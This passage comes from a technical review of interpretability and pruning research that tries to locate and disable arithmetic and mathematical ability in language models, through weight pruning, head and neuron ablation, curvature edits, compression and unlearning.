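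The pruned Llama could still write at length in some cases. When asked a multiple-choice question about a patient's diagnosis, it chose an option and defended it in a fluent paragraph. But the sentences in such a paragraph hardly depend on one another, so the example doesn't show whether the model could still reason step by step about something other than numbers.

Christ and colleagues also tested the pruned models on eight tasks not used to choose the weights. The models failed the three mathematical ones (MATH, MathQA and EGSM, a set of school word problems) but mostly kept their scores on the other five, which cover common sense, dialogue and predicting encyclopedia text. The dialogue test is uninformative, because no kind of pruning changed its score and the models' accuracy was apparently no better than chance before pruning. The remaining four need no written reasoning, so they have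 the same weakness as RACE and MMLU.

MathQA is the most useful of the eight because it is both mathematical and multiple-choice. Failing it suggests that the models lost some mathematics and not just the ability to write out solutions, although models this small may have scored near chance even before pruning. A better control would be a verbal task with several dependent steps and no numbers, such as working out a seating order from a list of clues.

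The scoring rule affects the results too. Shomali and colleagues scored every GSM8K answer by a strict rule, which requires the answer in a set phrase, and a loose rule, which accepts a number found more loosely in the text. With *K* at 0.1% and RACE as the ordinary text, the pruned Qwen3 4B scored about 65% by the strict rule and 36% by the loose one. With *K* at 0.001%, or about 16,000 weights pruned, the strict score rose from 73.5% to 87.7%, while the loose score rose only from 81.5% to 85.3%. The researchers read some of the answers and attributed most of the gain to the model following the worked examples more closely, by writing shorter solutions and putting the answer in the expected place.

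Some of the weights that score highest on mathematics problems seem to control how the model sets out an answer. At the 1% threshold, almost no mathematical ability is left under either scoring rule, so the loss isn't an artefact of scoring. The partial losses at lower thresholds are harder to interpret.

### Strengthening the same weights

If these weights support mathematics, making them slightly larger might improve it. Christ and colleagues multiplied the weights that MathNeuro selected by 1.1 in the four smaller models and by 1.01 in Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K scores rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4–17%, and scores on reading and general knowledge barely changed. Multiplying the weights by 1.01 to 1.05 raised MATH scores by 5–35% in relative terms.

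This is much weaker evidence than the pruning. On a test of 200 problems, 3 to 6 points is only 6 to 12 problems, and the researchers reported the best of several thresholds and scaling factors. Scaling random weights also helped some of the models. Shomali and colleagues got a relative gain of at most 9.7% in English from Llama 3.2 1B, about seven more problems. For the two larger models, the changes in English ranged from −1.4% to 2.4%, possibly because the scaling factor of 1.01 was too small. When they pruned the top 0.0001% of mathematics weights from Llama 3.2 1B, its GSM8K score also rose by 9.7%. If deleting weights can produce the same gain as strengthening them, a gain of that size is weak evidence of what the weights do.

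A higher score need not mean better reasoning either. In one problem from Christ and colleagues, two partners share a profit in the ratio 2:5, and the larger share is $2,500. The scaled model set up the wrong proportion, which would make the total profit $8,750. It then made an error in solving the proportion, arrived at the true total of $3,500, and went on to the correct final answer. Shomali and colleagues likewise found that most of the improved answers had corrected arithmetic but largely the same reasoning as before.

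Multiplying thousands of weights by a single factor is crude, and training the relevant components may work better. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* describes a method that looks for the decisive tokens in a model's reasoning and updates only the components involved. The method raised accuracy on mathematics by up to 11.4% while changing as little as 1.59% of the components.

### Where the weights are

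In Llama 3.2 1B, Christ and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of mathematics-specific weights in every layer, which they take as a sign that the model spreads mathematical reasoning throughout the network. But much of this evenness comes from the method. MathNeuro selects the top *K*% of weights within each layer, so every layer contributes the same share of candidates, and the counts can differ only in how many of those candidates also matter for ordinary text.

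Counting weights also doesn't measure how much each layer matters. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* describes experiments that disabled whole layers and found a few critical ones. Removing these cut accuracy on mathematics by up to 80%, while factual recall fell less. Both findings could be true if each layer has its share of weights that respond to mathematics but the model can do without most layers' contributions.

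Within the selected set, no small group of weights seems to be responsible for the collapse. Shomali and colleagues pruned random portions of the set, three times for each portion size, and GSM8K scores fell roughly in proportion to the number of weights removed. Scores varied little between repeats. If a few critical weights had caused the collapse, the scores would have varied widely, because some portions would have included those weights and others would have missed them. MathNeuro's effect therefore looks different from the sudden collapses under selective pruning, for which the leading explanation is the loss of a few critical neurons.

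The selected weights depend partly on the language of the problems. When Shomali and colleagues ran the selection separately on English, German, French and Hindi versions of GSM8K, the four sets overlapped only partly, with the most overlap in the middle layers. In most layers the overlap was well above that expected from independent random sets, and the researchers interpret this as a partially shared core for mathematics. Random sets are a fairly weak baseline, however, because a weight's size affects its score in every language, so the selections will favor the same large weights and overlap even if the texts have little in common.

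### Code, and retraining

Siam and colleagues extended this kind of test to code, but removed whole feed-forward neurons and used models already specialised in one subject. They ranked neurons by how much more active they were on the target task than on question answering and everyday dialogue, relative to each neuron's usual variation. Removing roughly the 10% of neurons most specific to the target task made performance collapse completely. By contrast, removing the 35% least specific lowered the 7-billion-weight mathematics model from 94.5% to 57.9% on GSM8K, and a coding model of the same size from 85.4% to 43.3% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

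The ranking clearly finds neurons that matter to the task. But Siam and colleagues expected code and mathematics to share structure, so they deliberately left mathematics out of the comparison text for code, and code out of the comparison text for mathematics. Their results therefore don't show that anyone could remove code and keep mathematics, which selective pruning failed to do.

Christ and colleagues did not test whether their pruned models could relearn mathematics. MathNeuro leaves over 98% of Llama 3.2 1B's weights untouched, including those like A1 that matter most to both mathematics and reading, which is some reason to expect that retraining would restore the skill quickly. In the experiments by Siam and colleagues, fine-tuning repaired much of the damage. After they removed 35% of the neurons from the larger mathematics model, two passes through 7,500 GSM8K training problems raised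 its score from 57.9% to 73.8%. But they had removed the neurons that mattered least to mathematics, so most of the skill was still there before fine-tuning.

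## Disabling the attention heads and neurons that carry out arithmetic

MathNeuro ranks weights by the size of their contributions on mathematics problems, without checking whether those contributions affect the answer. In circuit studies, researchers check this directly by changing the output of one component and observing the effect on the answer. They gradually identify the set of heads and neurons that the model needs for a task, called a circuit. In most of these studies, researchers wanted to explain how models calculate, and disabled components mainly to confirm that they had found the right ones. The studies therefore provide good evidence about which components arithmetic depends on, but much less about which other abilities are damaged when those components are disabled.

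### Path patching on one sum

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, searched Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, using a technique called path patching. One of their sums is "3 + 5 =", for which the model gives the correct next token, 8, a probability of 53%. They paired it with a version that looks similar but leaves nothing to calculate, "3 < 5 =", for which the model's top guess is 2. Testing one head then takes three steps:

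1. Run the model on both versions and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sum again, but at the last token replace the chosen head's output with its output from the altered version. Hold all other heads at their stored values from the original sum, so that the change can reach the answer only directly or through the feed-forward layers.
3. Compare the model's raw score for 8 (its logit) with the score before the swap.

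The effect of the head is the relative change:

effect = (patched score − original score) / original score

If the score fell from 20 to 17.2, for example, the effect would be −14%. The researchers repeated this for all 1,024 heads and averaged the results over many sentences.

The altered text limits what the test can find. Because "3 < 5 =" contains the same numbers as the original, a head that passed on the 3 in the same way in both versions would show no effect. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used a related technique but changed the numbers as well, pairing "226 − 68 =" with an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how far the probability of the right answer fell and how far that of the other problem's answer rose.

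### The key heads in LLaMA2-7B

Zhang and colleagues call a head a key head if swapping its output lowers the score of the right answer by more than 5%. Key heads make up fewer than 5% of all heads and are mostly in layers 12 to 17. Swapping the output of head 12.22 (head 22 in layer 12, counting from zero) has the largest effect, lowering the score by 14.0% on average. This head and head 13.11 attend mainly to the two numbers, while heads 14.2 and 11.8 attend to the operator, whether it appears as "+" or "plus". The feed-forward layers have almost no effect before about layer 17 and a much larger effect after that. The researchers infer that the heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last token and that later feed-forward layers compute the answer.

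They then knocked out the key heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the altered sentences. Knocking out the top ten cut accuracy on the researchers' own sums by 69%, whereas knocking out heads in random order changed it by no more than about 2%. Knocking out the key heads also lowered accuracy from 34.7% to 11.8% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems that the researchers hadn't used to find the heads.

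A new search using GSM8K word problems produced a top ten that included six heads from the original list. Disabling those six cut accuracy by 56% on the plain sums and 52% on GSM8K. Disabling the other four cut accuracy by 2% on the sums and 26% on GSM8K. These four attend to ordinary text, such as the unit "GB", so they probably help the model read the problem.

The paper reports only one test of whether knocking out the key heads damaged other skills. The model's score on MMLU's humanities questions fell from 42.9% to 42.6%, a loss of less than 2% of its points above chance. The paper's table of general benchmark scores comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned the top 32 heads to improve mathematics. The humanities result makes general damage unlikely, but few humanities questions depend on handling numbers, so it doesn't show whether the model could still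 compare prices, read a table or write code.

### Zeroing every head in turn

A more direct way to find the heads involved in arithmetic is to disable each one and check what the model gets wrong. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, did this with Llama-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA2-7B. They set the weights of one head at a time to zero and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems, repeating this for all 1,024 heads. The model's original accuracy was 74.8%. Accuracy fell by 2% or less for 976 of the heads and by 10 points or more for only three.

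| Head set to zero | All problems | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| 17.22 | 53.4% | 42.9% | 72.3% | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| 15.9 | 62.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| 14.19 | 62.7% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 51.3% | 13.8% |

Some heads are specific to one operation. Zeroing head 14.19 removed almost three-quarters of the model's ability to divide but lowered its addition accuracy by only about 4 points. Multiplication has no comparable head. Disabling the most important one cut accuracy by only about 11%, and Yu and Ananiadou leave explaining this to later work.

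They suggest that the important heads store memorised facts about single digits, such as 5 + 2 = 7. Their evidence is that the same heads mattered most for one-, two- and three-digit problems, and that the losses were similar whether or not a problem involved carrying. But heads that only fetched the numbers would produce the same pattern, because a model that can't access the numbers will fail at sums of any length. The attention patterns that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B make fetching the more natural explanation.

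### Neurons and the bag of heuristics

If the heads fetch the numbers, the feed-forward neurons that respond to those heads probably do the calculation. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed head 17.22 and gave the model "3+5=", the activation of one neuron in layer 28 fell from 6.21 to 0.95. This neuron raises the scores of "8", "eight", "VIII" and the French "huit". For each one-digit addition and subtraction problem, they listed the 99 neurons whose contribution to the answer had changed most. Disabling those 99 made the model fail on all of these problems, while disabling all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 reduced accuracy by only 3.9%.

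The list of neurons differs from one problem to the next, so the result doesn't show that 99 neurons hold all of the model's arithmetic. The neurons may also have other uses. One that promotes "eight" in several languages could also help the model count or give the date, and the researchers did not test what else the model lost.

Nikankin and colleagues studied how such neurons combine to produce an answer, mainly in Llama 3 8B, which reads any whole number up to 1,000 as one token. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a general procedure, like the column method taught in schools, or recalling each sum separately. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit.

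For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Weak rules like these can together produce an exact answer. In a simplified example, one group of neurons boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results that end in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and only 158 also fits the third. The model answers 158 because all three groups boost it.

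About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance on one operation. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one pattern the researchers had defined. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for an operation were unique to it, so removing one operation may damage the others without destroying them.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B that breaks them into thousands of simpler units, and found similar rules there. For "36+62=", three units bring the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 fits all three. The researchers also found that about a quarter of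 their units were spread over several of the original heads, and argue that a single head can serve several functions. Disabling a head may therefore remove parts of several functions without fully removing any of them.

To test whether the heuristics matter, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons belonging to one heuristic at a time. They then tested the model on 100 problems that fitted the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which the intact model could solve. Accuracy on the matching problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on the others generally fell by less. The model still solved about two-thirds of the matching problems, partly because every problem also fits other heuristics, whose neurons were still working.

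Disabling neurons from several heuristics that all fitted the same sum had a much larger effect. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. But the researchers chose a new set of neurons for each sum. Making a model unable to add at all would require disabling the neurons for every heuristic, which is a much larger intervention.

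*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) explains addition differently from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. It reports that GPT-J, an older model, represents numbers partly as positions on circles, like hours on a clock face. On this account, the circles provide redundancy because the model's other representation of numbers, as points along a line, is too imprecise for exact sums. Nikankin and colleagues think findings of this kind capture only part of a more complex mechanism. On either account, the model represents a sum in several overlapping ways, so losing one of them should cause errors but not eliminate addition.

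### How few heads a sum needs

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how much of Llama 3 8B they could disable before it could no longer do mental arithmetic. The model has to answer problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 in a single token, without writing out any steps.

In the first 15 of the reduced model's 32 layers, no token receives information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the sum. In the next two layers, the last token can attend to all the earlier ones. In the remaining layers, it attends essentially only to itself. On sums of the form A + B + C, the reduced model correctly answered 99.5% of those that the full model got right.

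Only the 64 heads in those two layers now carried numbers to the last token, and the researchers removed them one by one, starting with the least important. With 59 removed, accuracy was still 95.5%. Removing the next three reduced it to 93.0%, then 64.5%, then 8.5%. For A + B − C, accuracy was still 95.0% with 56 heads removed.

The researchers could remove nearly 60 of the 64 heads in two layers and keep 95% of accuracy, but only in a model they had already cut down. The experiment shows that a handful of heads can move the numbers to where the model uses them. The full model also depends on these two layers. When the researchers blocked the last token's attention to the sum in only the first layer, performance fell on every type of problem they tried, and when they blocked it in only the second, performance fell on all but two.

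The reduced model could add two numbers when prompted with "The sum of A and B is", but it failed almost completely when the same addition appeared in a story about cookies (0.5% of the full model's correct answers) or in a line of Python (0.1%). The full model solved over 99% of both kinds of problem. The model evidently needs additional parts to read an addition problem written as a story or code.

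### Heads shared with counting and the calendar

Attention heads used for arithmetic may also be used for other tasks. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for the heads that LLaMA2-7B needs to continue three kinds of sequence: numerals, number words and months. They found a set of roughly 80 to 90 heads for each kind. They then zeroed each set and gave the model 50 two-digit additions and 50 subtractions. The table shows the share of problems that the model failed.

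| Heads set to zero | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral set | 98% | 96% |
| Number-word set | 100% | 92% |
| Month set | 100% | 94% |
| 100 random heads | 32.8% | 20% |

The month set is the most interesting because Lan and colleagues found it without using any numbers. They conclude that sequence continuation, addition and subtraction share circuits. Head 16.0 provides some independent support for this. It is one of the three heads they single out as important for all three sequences, and it is also among Zhang and colleagues' top ten for arithmetic in the same model.

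The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the model needs these heads for nearly everything. Each set contains about one head in twelve, and a search for heads that a model can't do without will also pick up heads with such general uses. Random heads are a weak control for this, because most of them matter little to any task. A test on ordinary prose would have helped, but the other tests in the paper all involve numbers, dates or months. In one of them, which shows a loss outside arithmetic, the model with the numeral set zeroed stopped at June when asked to list the months of the year. If the sharing is real, disabling these heads to remove arithmetic should also damage counting and calendar tasks.

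### Does the skill live where ablation hurts?

A head can be necessary for arithmetic without containing the skill, so these results don't show that arithmetic is located in the key heads. If a head moves 47 and 83 to the last token, disabling it deprives later neurons of their input but leaves their weights intact. This would suppress the skill rather than remove it, and a little fine-tuning might restore it by training other heads to move the numbers. None of these studies tested whether fine-tuning restores the skill.

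A similar problem arises when the model writes out its reasoning, because the answer may be in the text before the model has to state it. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) examined heads that copy the answer from the written steps in small models of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. When the researchers disabled such heads, 14 of 21 wrong answers were two or three times the correct number, which they interpret as mistakes in recalculating it. They conclude that they had damaged copying rather than arithmetic in general, a distinction that an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

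It is also unsafe to conclude that a head is irrelevant because disabling it does no harm. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall and found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happens without retraining, because later layers receive a different input and respond differently. It also happened in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

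*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of this self-repair in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. Three heads copy the name into the answer, and two later heads normally lower the score of whatever earlier heads have copied. Disabling the copying heads leaves the later two with less to suppress, so the name's score falls less than it otherwise would. These two heads account for 39% of the self-repair, and backup heads that work differently provide some of the rest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair after ablating single heads in several families of models, though it was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts.

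Self-repair could explain why no single head seemed to matter much for multiplication in Llama-7B. It also means that path patching and knockouts measure different things. Path patching, as Zhang and colleagues used it, holds the other heads fixed, which prevents them from compensating. A knockout lets them compensate, so its result is closer to the effect of removing the head permanently. Anyone trying to remove the skill would also have to find the backups, perhaps by searching again after each removal, as selective pruning does.

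Disabling some heads can even improve arithmetic. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that disabling a few selected heads raised accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% in the small model SmolLM3 and from 68.0% to 74.3% in Llama 3.2 3B. Some heads evidently interfere with arithmetic, so a method that disables many heads at once may remove both helpful and harmful ones. The total drop in accuracy would then understate how much the helpful heads contributed.

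The method of ablation also matters. Yu and Ananiadou warn that setting a component to zero, adding noise and substituting another value may give different results. In the Gemma model that *The Readout Shortcut* covers, one head dominated under zero ablation, lowering the score by 19.4 points by itself, while mean ablation suggested that a group of heads mattered collectively. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of keeping the early layers from sharing information, and with each the reduced model got nothing right. Their own method worked because it replaced each token's activity with its average over sums of the same form. Those averages still contain the information that the input is, say, a sum of three numbers. The small circuit is therefore what the model needs to distinguish one such sum from another, but the model may need much more to recognise a sum in the first place.

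The choice made little difference in at least one case. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K.

| Five heads disabled | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K heads, set to zero | −40.6% | −60.2% | −1.0% |
| GSM8K heads, set to their average | −36.3% | −55.4% | −1.0% |

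Disabling five random heads instead lowered the GSM8K score by about 6%, with a standard deviation almost as large, and left arithmetic roughly unchanged. This is the best evidence of selectivity among the circuit studies because it includes general tasks, a random control and both kinds of ablation. Zhang and colleagues report only one humanities score, while Yu and Ananiadou, Nikankin and colleagues, and Lan and colleagues measured the damage only on arithmetic and related prompts.

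Disabling five heads still did not remove the skill. The model kept much of its score on GSM8K, whereas MathNeuro reduced the same model's score to almost nothing. Most of this work uses short sums because path patching is easiest when the answer is a single token, but a model that fails at those may still solve a problem when it can write out the steps. *Thought Anchors* (2025) suggests that written reasoning can survive the loss of many heads. It tested a model with 1,920 heads that solved 64.1% of a set of competition problems, and disabling 128 heads made no significant difference. The model still solved 28% of the problems with 512 of the heads that the researchers thought most important for reasoning disabled, over a quarter of the total, and 37% with 512 others disabled. The researchers hadn't chosen those heads for arithmetic, so the comparison with sums is loose.

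## Skills damaged when something else was the target

Researchers sometimes damage a skill by accident while removing something else. Because they didn't choose which weights to edit based on that skill, the damage may show which skills depend on parts of the network that little else uses. In the clearest case, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, to stop it from reciting memorised passages. The edit, described in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, largely worked, but it also made the model worse at arithmetic.

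### How the edit works

The edit treats a weight matrix as a sum of many directions, each of which links one pattern in the layer's input to one pattern in its output:

*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ

Here *v*ⱼ is the input pattern, *u*ᵢ is the output pattern and *C*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model to estimate how much its loss (its error in predicting text) depends on each direction. They measured μⱼ, the average squared strength of *v*ⱼ in the input, and λᵢ, the average squared sensitivity of the loss to changes in the output along *u*ᵢ. The importance of a direction is the product:

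Πᵢⱼ = λᵢμⱼ

This approximates the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move along that direction. Unlike the Wanda score used in MathNeuro, it does not include the size of the weights.

The edit ranks the directions by importance, keeps the top ones that together account for 60% of the total, and deletes the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. The ranking doesn't require a list of memorised passages, though the researchers did use such passages to choose the layers.

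The edit estimates a direction's importance by averaging over many texts, so a direction that only a few texts use looks unimportant. Suppose a small shift along direction A raises the loss by 1 unit on each of 1,000 texts, while the same shift along direction B raises it by 100 units on one text and 0 on the rest. The averages are 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so the edit deletes B first, even though one text depends heavily on it. Recited passages tend to rely on directions like B, but anything else the model does rarely might rely on them too.

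### What the model lost

Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of the memorised test passages word for word. Afterwards, it completed 3.4% of those from its training data and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on each kind of task. Open-book questions come with a text containing the answer, while closed-book questions require the model to recall it.

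| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised text | 3–16% |

These shares include correct guesses, which inflate the results of logic tests with only two possible answers. Correcting for guessing would narrow the gap between logic and mathematics, but probably wouldn't close it.

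Two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, give a fairer comparison because both use the same format. The mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model lost more than half of its above-chance score in mathematics and none in computer science.

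In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote identical reasoning and correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160. The original model then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 260, but the edited model got 220. This is better evidence of damage to arithmetic itself than the MathNeuro example, in which the pruned model attempted no calculation. But the edited model's answers didn't always follow the original's so closely.

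Scores above 100% on logic are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. In one true-or-false problem the researchers show, only the edited model answered correctly, but it made the same evaluation error as the original model. It reached the right answer only because it kept an "and" that the original had changed to "or".

### Memorised sums or precise calculation

Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised individual sums, in which case an edit that removes memorised text would remove them too. Or it may calculate the answers, but with precise machinery that few other inputs use. In the edited layers, arithmetic problems activated the low-importance directions more strongly, relative to the high-importance ones, than ordinary text did, as both explanations predict.

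OLMo-2's training data are public, so researchers could count how often each sum appears there to test whether the model memorises sums or calculates them. If it memorises them, the edit should mostly spare common sums and destroy rare ones. Facts showed roughly this pattern. Accuracy on the largest city of a country changed by at most a few points, while accuracy on the chief executive of a company fell by 78%. If the model calculates, the losses should depend less on frequency and more on features such as the size of the numbers or the need to carry.

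The most decisive test would use sums that the original model gets right but that never appear in its training data. The model can't have memorised those, so if the edited model failed on them as often as on common sums, memorisation would not explain the damage. The researchers' two-digit problems are unsuitable because there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and the training data probably contain most of their sums. Four-digit problems would be more suitable because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

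Nikankin and colleagues found that other models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons respond to patterns in the numbers rather than to a single sum. This supports an explanation based on narrow calculation. The wrong total of 220 has the correct first and last digits, which could result from losing one of several overlapping rules, but a single example is weak evidence.

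Arithmetic may also simply be easy to break. The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, so it did some general damage, and exact sums leave little room for error. The paper's main comparisons are with two other targeted edits, but random damage that raised perplexity by the same amount would be a better control.

The edit is too imprecise to remove only arithmetic. According to *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), this type of edit doesn't allow the fine-grained deletion that unlearning requires.

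### Which skills fail first under compression

Compression studies come close to providing the missing control. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by pruning them or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They want to keep every skill, so any loss is unintended.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, applied four kinds of random damage and three compression methods to eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On 16 tasks with short answers, the skills failed in nearly the same order whichever kind of random damage they used (the median correlation was 0.90). Within each model, compression followed much the same order. The share of a task's above-chance score that survives is roughly

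*c* ≈ exp(−*n* · *h*)

where *h* is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and *n* is the fragility of the task. If one task keeps 80% of its score, a task that is four times as fragile keeps 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

The best predictor of fragility was the margin by which the intact model scored the correct answer above the best wrong one. In an exploratory analysis, fragility rose roughly with the inverse square of this margin, so a task with half the margin was about four times as fragile. Addition problems also became more fragile with each extra number, in all 20 combinations of model and damage that the researchers compared.

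Random damage also removed facts with rare answers before facts with common ones, even though it doesn't single out rarely used directions. This similarity weakens the inference from the curvature edit. Losing a skill early is therefore only weak evidence that the skill depends on narrow machinery. A small margin may be enough to explain the early loss of long sums.

A skill's fragility also depends on the form of the answer. Writing an answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, and writing it twice in a set format was about 8 times as fragile. Many published comparisons test mathematics with written answers but knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of fragile tasks. In nine of them, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same format. For example,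 Kelly Marchisio and colleagues had reported that quantization harms mathematics most, but the gap disappeared in three of five settings.

*UniComp* (2026) reports that after Wanda pruning, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its performance on knowledge but only 40% on reasoning. The curvature edit did nearly the reverse, harming factual recall and sparing logic. The test format probably accounts for some of this contrast, because the knowledge tests in *UniComp* were multiple-choice. The damage also varies with the type of reasoning. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), quantized Qwen2.5 models lost the most performance on competition mathematics that required long chains of steps and exact arithmetic, and less on problems based on direct recall or simpler numbers.

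For tasks with longer answers, there seems to be no general order of fragility. Wang and Bagci tested four models on four such tasks, including GSM8K and coding, and only 10 of the 16 model-task pairs kept roughly the same position under pruning as under random noise. GSM8K was more fragile under pruning in three of the four models. Cheng, Wu and colleagues compressed twelve public models in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) and found no fixed order among mathematics, code and question answering. However, they measured how well the models predicted reference answers, not whether the models could solve the problems.

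The strongest evidence that compression can damage arithmetic itself comes from removing whole layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested pruned models on problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, which have a one-digit answer and require no written steps. Removing a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy across three model families to 29%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten digits. In a word problem about eggs, a pruned model planned the solution correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

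Removing a single layer from Llama 3.1 8B hurt its performance on these sums most when the layer was near the middle. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B moves numbers to the last token in roughly the same layers, so removing one of them may only stop the numbers from reaching the calculation.

Retraining doesn't necessarily repair the damage. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Pruning lowered accuracy on the one-digit problems from 58% to 13%, barely above chance, and the model still hadn't regained the skill after the retraining and a further round of fine-tuning. Minitron's pruning ratio and training data differed from those in the researchers' own experiments, so this result is only suggestive.

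When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 from Qwen2.5 7B, the code the model wrote had many more mismatched brackets, which are enough to stop a program from running. Summarisation still worked after the removal of most single layers.

### When the target is a set of facts

Unlearning facts can also destroy mathematical ability, but this seems to depend mainly on the method. Researchers often use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, which they teach to a model and then try to remove. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) tries several methods of removing some of these authors and compares the resulting scores on GSM8K, a math benchmark. The skill was almost completely destroyed by gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text, and by GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on data the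 model should retain. RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text in a random direction, left a score of 47.1%, but according to the paper it didn't remove the knowledge. The paper's own method left a score of 42.3%.

The invented authors were the same in every case, so the differences must come from the methods. A collapse in mathematical performance after gradient ascent is therefore poor evidence that arithmetic depends on the same mechanisms as the removed facts.

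Gentler unlearning methods can leave a model able to do mathematics and write code. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) removed knowledge of invented authors from Llama 3.2 3B with SimNPO, which pushes less hard against an answer once the model is unlikely to give it. They then tried adding a training term that separates the model's internal representations of the data to be forgotten from those of the data to be kept.

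| Test | SimNPO | SimNPO with the added term |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.4% | 65.4% |
| HumanEval | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| MBPP | 44.8% | 44.2% |

All three differences are within 1.2 standard errors, so the added term did no measurable harm. Both columns describe models after unlearning, so comparing them can't show whether unlearning itself did harm. Still, a model that solves 64% of GSM8K problems has clearly not lost the skill.

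In experiments on removing hazardous knowledge, the damage to other skills also depends on the method. These experiments often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. Tang and Khanna report that RMU and GradDiff lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an older open model, on the cyber questions to 28% and 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score was 57.1% after RMU but only 48.6% after GradDiff. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, a variant of gradient ascent aimed at the biology questions lowered the MMLU score to 22%, no better than guessing.

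These results give much less evidence about which skills are most at risk. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) reports that RMU lowered three models' scores on WMDP to about 30%, while general capability was at 52%, which the paper counts as preserved. An overall score like this could easily hide a loss as specific as the one Merullo and colleagues found, where mathematics fell sharply and computer science didn't change.

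## Switching off the neurons of one human language

*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced LAPE, a method for finding the neurons that a model uses for one human language. Disabling less than 0.3% of a model's neurons, chosen this way, can cut the quality of its answers in one language by about half. But answers in other languages also get worse, and a model that stops answering in Japanese may still understand it. LAPE works less well on programming languages and mathematics, where other researchers later had mixed results.

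### How LAPE chooses neurons

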